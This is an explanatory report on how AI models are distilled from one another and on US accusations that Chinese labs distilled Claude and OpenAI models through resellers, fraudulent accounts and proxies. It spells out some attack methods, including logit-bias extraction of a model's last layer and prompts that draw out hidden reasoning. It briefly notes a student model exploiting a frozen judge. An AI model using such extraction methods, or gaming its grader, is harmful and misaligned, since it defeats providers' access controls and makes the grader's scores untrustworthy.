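# Distillation of Frontier AI Models and the Incentive to Steal Them

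## Distillation, model weights and the question of theft

Distillation is a way of training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Researchers have used it for more than a decade, mostly to turn large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Since early 2025, the United States and China have also been in dispute over it. American AI companies accuse Chinese competitors of sending huge numbers of questions to their models, often through fraudulent accounts, and training on the answers. The White House made a similar accusation in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and called distillation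 the core of their AI development.

Distillation counts as unauthorized when someone does it at scale while breaking the provider's terms or getting around its access controls. Officials and companies also call this adversarial or illicit distillation, or a distillation attack. Distillation captures only what a model shows its users. A government that wanted more would have to recruit an insider, obtain internal documents, or break in and copy the model itself. Some therefore worry that this limit, or a crackdown on distillation, could push states toward theft.

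### Weights and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple computing units arranged in layers, with connections of varying strength between them. The model's weights are the numbers that represent those strengths. Developers train the network by repeatedly showing it examples, measuring its errors and slightly adjusting the weights to reduce them. The trained weights are stored as a set of files. Anyone who has the files, and the software and chips to run them, can use the model without asking its developer, train it further and remove its safeguards.

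In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to make it usable. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and is rewarded for success, which makes successful strategies more likely. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

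The Chinese company DeepSeek described these stages unusually openly in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the model at the centre of the early dispute. DeepSeek started from an existing base model of its own and first tried reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple rules rewarded those with a correct result in the right format. Its first-attempt success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore first collected thousands of readable worked examples, then alternated reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Finally, it distilled R1 into several smaller models.

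The example answers in such a sequence can come from people, the developer's own models or a rival's model. A rival's model can also grade the attempts during reinforcement learning.

### What an outsider can learn from

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, mostly keep their weights private, though some developers, including DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Customers reach a closed model through an API, an interface through which their software sends a request and receives an answer, which is mostly just text. The model produces this text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs have returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and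 colleagues wrote that they knew of no commercial service that returned the full set.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. The trace is valuable training material because it contains the method as well as the result, and labs often hide it. OpenAI hid the trace of o1, its first reasoning model, as Nolan reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (2025).

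The kind of distillation a developer can do depends on how much of the teacher model it can see. Black-box distillation uses only the teacher's inputs and outputs. The developer collects pairs of questions and answers, then fine-tunes the student model on them. White-box distillation requires the teacher's weights. *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes how a developer with the weights can align the student's internal representations with the teacher's. Training on the teacher's full output probabilities falls between the two. It doesn't strictly require the weights, but it does require an interface that commercial providers don't offer. A Chinese lab querying an American model through an ordinary account can therefore do only black-box distillation, perhaps with some reasoning traces it has extracted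 from the model.

Most distillation is unremarkable. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own flagship models, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers train custom versions of its models. Both examples come from *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper by the Washington think tank CNAS that otherwise treats the Chinese campaigns as a serious threat. Open-weight developers often permit distillation in their licences. Some American companies also distil models without permission. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another. So the complaint against Chinese labs is more about scale, concealment and who benefits than about the technique.

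### Three ways to acquire a rival's capability

Politicians often call unauthorized distillation "model theft", but Sokhansanj points out that someone who distills a closed model never enters the developer's internal systems or obtains the model's weights or source code. The conduct may still be unlawful on other grounds. A lab or government that wants what a rival has can learn from the rival's outputs, obtain its secrets through people or documents, or take the weights.

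| Route | What it needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from outputs | Access to the model, directly or through resellers; a decent base model; computing power for training | A student with some of the teacher's skills, but no weights or code |
| Obtaining secrets | An insider, a well-informed recruit or access to internal files | Knowledge of methods, data, software or hardware; the recipient must still train a model |
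| Stealing weights | An intrusion or an insider with access; a way to move very large files out; chips and software to run the model | The model itself, ready to run and modify, though not the knowledge of how to build its successor |

The routes call for different defences. CNAS notes that labs have spent heavily on protecting their weights, but distillation bypasses that protection because it does not require access to the weights. Even a perfect system for spotting suspicious API accounts would not stop an engineer from copying documents. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google software engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China, as Axios recalled in its report on the White House accusation.

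Stealing weights can also give an outsider access to models that distillation cannot reach. Labs hold models that they have not released, either because testing is unfinished or because they have chosen to keep them for internal use. In 2025, for example, an experimental OpenAI model that the public could not use solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An outsider cannot distill a model that it cannot query, so the release gap, the difference between a lab's best internal model and the best one available to the public, limits what distillation can deliver at any given moment.

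Labs can protect capabilities from distillation by withholding them from released models. In January 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company's countermeasures included "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released models". Withholding capabilities also leaves more of what a rival might want accessible only to insiders or intruders, which is one reason to take the worry about theft seriously.

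### From compression to accusation

Distillation was developed because a large model, or a group of models voting together, gives better answers than a small one but costs too much to run for millions of users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had shown that a small model could learn much of what such a group had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) generalised the idea and named it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained the small model to match the probabilities the large one gave to every possible answer, which they called soft targets, because the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. A model given a picture of a BMW should assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than "carrot". In a test on handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained the usual way made 146. The smaller network made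 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities.

All this assumed that the same people controlled both models. A year later Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied whether an outsider could copy a model by paying to query it. They found that many of the small models behind commercial prediction services were easy to copy. Logistic regression, for instance, turns a weighted sum of *d* input features into a probability, and has *d* + 1 unknown numbers. Each probability the service returns gives one equation in those unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them. The researchers tested their attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, 650 queries over 70 seconds produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input tested. Returning only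 the predicted category did not stop the attacks, but some then needed up to 100 times as many queries.

That kind of exact copying has not carried over to large language models. Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries, and worked out the width of a third. This was the first time anyone had extracted precise internal information from commercial language models through their APIs. The final layer is only a small part of a model, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the work. Queries can teach a student to behave like a modern language model, but no published method recovers that model's full weights through its API.

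Distillation became a political issue in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek said that the model rivalled leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, and technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion in value in a day. Within days, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation but gave none. OpenAI said only that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", and declined to give details.

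DeepSeek answered that September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model, trained on the web, would have absorbed any AI-written text already there. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that he could not be completely sure, but other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe could work without such examples. This evidence makes the denial plausible but doesn't prove it, since DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's examples without needing them, and it did not publish its training data.

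OpenAI has since hardened its position. In a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The NSA, CISA and FBI now state that DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and its sister model V3. But their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after R1's release that January and outside the agencies' own window of late 2024 to mid-2025. Either some of the listed material concerns later versions or the dates are wrong.

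### The claim that distillation's limits lead to theft

Several writers link distillation and theft, but not always as cause and effect. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), an advocacy paper, argues that China's weaknesses in AI have driven it to illegitimate means, and lists distillation and direct theft side by side. CNAS likewise treats industrial espionage and distillation as parallel responses to a shortage of computing power, along with efforts to get around the shortage, such as chip smuggling. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, see a growing incentive to steal weights but attribute it to models becoming more powerful and more expensive to build. On any of these accounts, a state might steal weights regardless of how well distillation worked.

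The stronger claim is that the limits of distillation themselves make theft more likely. It needs four things to be true, and could fail at any of them:

1. **Distillation falls short.** In one sense it must, because a student needs an existing teacher and so distillation cannot by itself push the frontier forward. The open question is how far behind it leaves the student, and how much further behind once labs defend their APIs.
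2. **The shortfall matters to states.** A company may do good business with a model that is slightly worse and much cheaper. A government would have to want something that such a model cannot give it, for instance in cyber operations or in speeding up AI research.
3. **Theft would fill it.** The stolen weights or secrets would have to supply what is missing, to a thief with enough chips and skilled people to use them, before the next generation of models makes them stale.
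4. **States act on that.** Governments would have to attempt thefts that they would otherwise have left alone. Espionage against AI companies is not enough to show this, because states spy on valuable industries anyway. Nor is official tolerance of distillation: the American agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The evidence would have to connect an attempted theft to something that the state could not get, or could no longer get, by asking a model questions.

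## How one model is trained on another's answers

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a teacher model, saves some of its answers, and uses them at a particular point in training a student model. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. It works only as part of a longer training process, where it can let a developer speed up or skip certain phases.

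### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In the original method, a developer runs a set of inputs through the teacher and stores its probabilities for every possible output, which for a language model means every possible next token. The developer then shows the student the same text and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the stored ones. If *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for a word *w* and *q*(*w*) is the student's, the loss at each position is the cross-entropy:

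*L* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*), summed over the whole vocabulary.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split this loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of its spread, which the student cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)].

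The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so lowering the loss means lowering the divergence.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into the", and only three words can follow. The teacher gives "cup" a probability of 0.7, "mug" 0.2 and "sink" 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, which measure information in nats, the divergence is

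0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats.

Hinton and colleagues also softened the teacher's probabilities. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each output and then converts the logits into probabilities. The researchers divided every logit by a number called the temperature before the conversion, which flattens the probabilities when the temperature is above 1. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so unlikely words have more influence on the student. They trained the student at the same raised temperature and returned it to 1 for normal use. When they knew the correct answers, they added a second cross-entropy loss on those answers, and found that it worked best with a much lower weight than the loss for matching the teacher.

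In one of their experiments, they removed every handwritten 3 from the examples used to train the student. After they corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

### Imitating sampled answers

An outsider who has only text can fine-tune the student on pairs of prompts and teacher's answers, which *SODA* (2026), a paper on black-box methods, calls the dominant approach. Toner describes it as a way of creating synthetic training data, somewhat different from the 2015 technique. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

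*L* = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), summed over the positions *t* in the answer.

At each position, the student receives the prompt and the teacher's answer so far. Its loss increases as the probability it gives to the teacher's next token decreases. This loss is the earlier cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities replaced by 1 for the token it wrote and 0 for all others.

That replacement throws away a lot of information. A training step pushes each word's logit up or down in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. In the coffee example, the pushes are as follows:

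| What the student trains on | "cup" | "mug" | "sink" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| One sample: "cup" (70% of the time) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| One sample: "mug" (20%) | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| One sample: "sink" (10%) | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

No single sample gives the right correction. If the teacher happens to write "mug", the student moves further towards a word it already gives too much probability. But the three sampled rows, weighted by how often each occurs, average to exactly the first row. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, therefore treats sampled text as an unbiased substitute for the full probabilities.

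Estimating the probabilities from samples takes many samples. After 100 samples of the same sentence, the measured share of "cup" would typically be off by nearly 0.05, and reducing that error to 0.005 would take about 10,000. Ten samples would miss "sink" about a third of the time. Rarer outputs take even more samples. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 that a model gives a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3. Full probabilities would show this in one query, whereas sampling would take about a million queries to produce a single "3".

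Developers collect answers to many different prompts, rather than thousands of answers to the same one, and rely on the student model to generalise across similar prompts. This is probably one reason the alleged campaigns involve so many exchanges.

### Adding the reasoning

To distil reasoning, the developer asks the teacher model for its reasoning trace as well as its answer, then saves both with the question as a single example. The loss stays the same but now also covers every token of the trace, so the student learns to write out the steps before it answers. For a competition problem whose answer is one number, the trace can add thousands of tokens showing how to solve it.

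*DeepSeek-R1* describes a large authorized example. DeepSeek trained six open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on 800,000 samples, using only supervised fine-tuning and going through the data two or three times. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how other groups then built public datasets from R1's traces, mostly for mathematics and coding. They kept traces that had passed some form of validation, which matters because a model learns to imitate bad arguments as readily as good ones during fine-tuning.

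Labs often hide their models' original reasoning traces, so an outsider may have to get the model to write its reasoning into the visible answer. The American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the Chinese company Alibaba did this with a fixed instruction in every request. According to Anthropic, Alibaba converted the results into fine-tuning data and used them to help train three generations of its Qwen models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes an earlier case in which DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer. A trace produced that way may not match how Claude originally reached the answer, but it can still be a useful worked example for a student model.

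### Writing tasks and cleaning data

In one method, the teacher writes problems for the student to solve rather than answers for it to imitate. The developer asks the teacher for new problems, along with solutions and tests that check whether a solution works, and stores these as a training environment. During reinforcement learning, the student attempts the problems and the tests determine its reward. Anthropic says that generating tens of thousands of such tasks was one purpose of the campaigns it detected. In its later report, Anthropic says that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, had Claude reconstruct software projects from saved conversations so that a student could practise in them.

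In data cleaning, the developer sends the teacher documents or worked solutions it already has, asks which to discard or asks for corrected versions, and keeps what passes. According to CNAS, developers can do this before pre-training to remove junk and duplicates, and with fine-tuning data to catch subtle errors of reasoning. The teacher then influences the student mainly through the selection of its training data.

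The number of exchanges in a campaign does not reliably show how many answers the student model trained on. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June 2026 to the Chinese company Zhipu, and says most of them were used to clean outputs already taken from Claude. An answer could pass through the teacher model several times before it became a training example, or never become one.

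### The teacher as judge

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of the several answers that the student writes to a question. Simple rules like those DeepSeek used for R1 can supply the score when the answer is a number. They help little with judging, for example, whether a program converted into another language still does everything the original did, a task that CNAS says needs a highly capable grader. A developer can instead send the student's answers to the teacher with a rubric, a list of criteria to mark against, and use the teacher's marks as rewards. Or it can store the marks and use them to train its own reward model, which predicts the marks the teacher would give. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for rubric-based grading.

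Training compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, making answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. A useful judge therefore has to distinguish between mediocre answers as well as recognise excellent ones.

### Grading the student's own attempts

One weakness of fine-tuning on the teacher's text is that the student always continues from the teacher's words during training, but from its own in use. An early mistake can put it in a situation that the teacher's answers never covered, where it is more likely to make another. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result in which a small error rate leads to a total error that grows with the square of the answer's length.

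On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher grade text that the student wrote. In the procedure that Thinking Machines Lab describes, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. In the coffee example, the student gets ln(0.7/0.5), or about +0.34, for writing "cup", −0.41 for "mug" and −0.69 for "sink". Weighted by how often the student picks each word, the average reward is about −0.092. This is the negative of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from student to teacher, so raising the reward brings the two models closer together.

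The student learns where it went wrong as well as whether it did. In one test question, the right answer was zero because ice cubes melt in a frying pan, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalised the words that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before. Because the feedback is so detailed, the method needs little computing time. Alibaba's Qwen team used it to get better mathematics results than with ordinary reinforcement learning, in about a tenth of the computing time.

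This form of grading requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI's API once returned these probabilities when two settings were used together, but the company disabled that combination in 2023. Researchers have since looked for methods that don't need the probabilities.

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected answers to 200,000 prompts from GPT-5-Chat, the teacher. They then trained a model, called a discriminator, to distinguish those answers from the student's. The student received a higher reward for answers that the discriminator scored as more like the teacher's. Both models kept training, so the discriminator adapted as the student improved. The method requires only one set of ordinary answers from the teacher.

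Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the teacher more heavily in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. For each problem, they collected four answers from the teacher and eight attempts by the student. The teacher compared the two groups and wrote four to twelve weighted criteria. It then checked each attempt against every criterion without seeing which model had written the attempt. The reward was the combined weight of the criteria the attempt met, as a share of the total weight. In one number-theory problem, a partly correct attempt scored 0.77 and a fluent but invented one scored 0.23. With a single overall mark instead, the same attempts scored 0.70 and 0.55.

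In a matched test, this text-only method did better on all four sets of competition problems than two methods that used the teacher's probabilities. When one right and one wrong attempt were picked at random, the rubric scored the right one higher about 90% of the time. The teacher's probability for the student's text was higher for the right one only 35% of the time, worse than chance, perhaps because the teacher gave familiar-sounding mistakes a higher probability than correct solutions in an unfamiliar style. The test used only small open models and mathematics, so the advantage may not carry over to other work. The result suggests that hiding probabilities hinders a distiller less than the coffee example alone would imply, as long as the teacher will still mark the student's work.

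### Why the teacher's level is not a strict ceiling

With pure imitation, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so training does not reward the student for outperforming the teacher. Training with a judge can, because the student generates its own solutions and the judge only has to recognise a good one.

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one in a large network can be very hard. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports experiments in which models learned to verify such routes accurately without being able to produce them. *RLSR* (2025) adds that tools can widen this gap, since a judge that can run code may check by brute force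 what the student had to work out by reasoning.

Suppose a student solves a hard problem in only one of every twenty attempts, using a method that the teacher would never have written down. In 16 attempts, it has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If the judge scores the successful attempt above the others, training makes that method more likely, and later attempts can build on it. The same can happen without a judge when the teacher has supplied problems with automatic tests.

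The student's improvement is then limited by the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that no model can exceed this limit. In its simulation, a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picked the answer it scored highest out of 4,096, and achieved only half the gain of a perfect judge. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) identifies two ways improvement can stop when the judge stays fixed: the judge may no longer be able to rank the student's answers, or the student may learn to exploit the judge's errors. Ye and colleagues saw the second happen when they froze their discriminator. After about 300 training steps, the student began to produce very long answers, of up to 1,300 tokens.

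Facts are harder to check than puzzle answers, because checking an obscure date may require already knowing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test in which models were no better at checking answers than at giving them on a set of factual questions, but it disputes that this holds for facts in general. Even in mathematics, a student model can surpass its teacher, but this is far from usual. In the matched test by Hong and colleagues, the student closed about three-quarters of the gap but remained well below its teacher.

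### Recovering actual parameters

In all of these methods, the student has its own weights, not a copy of the teacher's. Recovering the teacher's weights through an API is a separate problem. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer of some older models this way.

Their attack relied on the shape of that layer. The layer multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width, by a matrix to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The width is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same *h* patterns. Once an outsider has collected more than *h* lists, any further list is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives the width, and standard linear algebra then recovers the matrix, up to an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

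The commercial APIs did not return all the logits, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API gave probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bonus, called a logit bias, to chosen tokens. The researchers used a large bonus to push four tokens into the top five alongside a reference token. They could then calculate the four original logits relative to the reference and repeat the process with the next four tokens. In this basic form, the method takes about 25,000 queries per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

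Extracting the last layer cost about $4 for ada, an older OpenAI model with a width of 1,024, and about $12 for babbage, which has a width of 2,048. The researchers recovered only the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full matrices would cost around $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked them not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

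OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs in ways similar to the defences the researchers proposed, such as removing the logit bias or refusing requests that combined it with output probabilities. Refusing the combination would make the attack about ten times as expensive while leaving each feature available on its own.

The last layer alone isn't enough to run the model, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer beneath. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) offers a reason. Queries can't distinguish between sets of weights that always produce the same outputs. In a small artificial model, 87.5% of the numbers in one matrix below the last layer could change without affecting any output, and models with different internal widths could also produce identical outputs. Khilar showed this only for the artificial model and left a general proof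 for realistic designs as an open problem.

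## How Chinese labs are said to have reached American models

All these methods need a supply of answers from the teacher model, which American labs try to keep from Chinese competitors. Anthropic, for instance, says it offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. According to the American accusations, Chinese labs get around such restrictions through a market of intermediaries that mostly serves other customers.

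### The route of a request

An engineer at a lab in Hangzhou who wants Claude's answers to 50,000 coding problems could send the problems to a transfer station, a reseller that passes requests to American models while hiding who sent them. The station spreads the requests over a pool of API keys, the password-like strings that identify a customer's account. Willison describes the software for this as free, open-source and legitimate in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, a note on an investigation by Matt Lenhard.

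The station needs a steady supply of accounts because providers keep banning them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the supply chain that provides them. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk, some sell foreign phone numbers for text-message verification, and others handle payment in Chinese currency. If the provider asks for identity documents, intermediaries forge them. If that fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the identity check in person.

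Other accounts belong to legitimate customers whose keys were stolen. Programmers often leave keys in published software by mistake. Anthropic describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys. It says members of the same network stole another key, which stayed in use for about three weeks. Anthropic doesn't connect this network to distillation, but it says that transfer stations also use stolen keys.

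The request also has to appear to come from a permitted country. A residential proxy sends it through a home internet connection, so the provider sees a household's IP address. According to Anthropic, Alibaba combined such proxies with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards across nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned those accounts, quickly moved to a second pool. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, allegedly used accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

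Cloud platforms and routing services also provide access to American models. A cloud platform may sell access to an American lab's models alongside its own computing services, while a routing service such as OpenRouter gives customers one interface to many companies' models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that some of these services automatically obscure information about the user. They also say that Chinese companies spread requests across several providers, so that none sees the whole pattern, and switch automatically when one blocks them. Some Chinese companies reportedly save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

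A request from an engineer at a Chinese lab may look to Claude like the work of a small business in Osaka, and it may share an account with strangers' requests. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated traffic. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An accusation that mentions thousands of fraudulent accounts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the lab opened them or was their only user.

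### Who else buys, and why it is so cheap

The market's ordinary customers include professors, students, software developers, hobbyists and small resellers, according to Uren, who draws on research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. High volume alone doesn't show that a customer is training a model. Anthropic describes a Chinese dating-app studio that used Claude to impersonate people looking for a partner, mostly through accounts tied to Chinese proxy networks. Its personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, a daily rate close to the one Anthropic attributes to Zhipu's distillation.

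Qian's account, ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, says that buyers can usually get tokens at 10% of the official price. Some offers are far cheaper, including $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or roughly two cents on the dollar, which Lenhard's investigation found, as quoted by skybrian in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*. The most reputable stations charge more. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* puts their price for Claude Opus 4.8 at $7.50 per million output tokens, compared with $4.20 for Zhipu's own GLM-5.2.

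Fraud explains part of the discount. Operators collect free trial credits with automatically created accounts, pay with stolen cards, or use the service and then reverse the card payment. They also divide one subscription among many customers. Some cheat their buyers by charging for Claude while sending requests to a cheaper model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* also reports this practice, citing Qian's research.

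The rest comes from selling conversations. A station handles both the request and the answer, so it can keep copies and sell them to companies that train models. A few stations are free because collecting this data is their main purpose.

A lab that buys such logs doesn't have to contact Claude at all. The provider sees only a student or a programmer at work, and can't identify the lab by its prompts because the lab hasn't sent any. But the lab can't choose the questions, and since some stations substitute cheaper models, it can't be sure that Claude wrote the answers.

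### Customers' requests and purchased transcripts

Anthropic accuses several labs of using other people's conversations in this way. SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges with Claude.

MiniMax allegedly set up its own transfer station through a shell company that doesn't disclose its owner. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax built the service to harvest conversations. That is some evidence, but a reseller might also stock only American models because its Chinese customers can buy domestic ones elsewhere. The hidden ownership is harder to explain innocently, but that claim also comes only from Anthropic.

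Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the replies and extracted Claude's reasoning for training. DeepSeek allegedly looked for requests that seemed to come from coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and sent some of them to Claude Opus.

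This would have given the labs realistic tasks that are hard to invent, and their customers better answers. It also means that some of the exchanges Anthropic counted were partly for serving customers. Xiaomi, by contrast, allegedly answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions and replayed them through Claude later. Most of that traffic started when a free trial of a new MiMo model was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect material.

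The customers probably had no idea. The forwarded requests included names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords.

### The disclosures from February to September 2026

Three American companies made accusations in February. OpenAI told Congress in a memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security. It added that most of the hostile activity it saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Google published a threat report on distillation, which Uren counts among the complaints against Chinese companies. Anthropic gave the most detail, reporting more than 16 million exchanges, most of them by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

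In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts. In September, it published a report on seven labs, in which it put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges. The table shows Anthropic's counts, along with daily averages calculated from them where Anthropic gave a time period.

| Disclosed | Lab | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
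|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | – |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
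| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| September | SenseTime, MiniMax | Not given | Not given | – |

The two Alibaba figures both cover May and the first days of June, so they shouldn't be added together. If both are right, the later count includes at least 122 million exchanges that the earlier one did not. Either the traffic grew sharply after 5 June, or Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Growth is plausible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about one request per account every 100 seconds.

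In their advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). Anthropic's list of seven labs leaves out StepFun but includes Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies put the total at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since late 2024. They also say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model by mid-2026.

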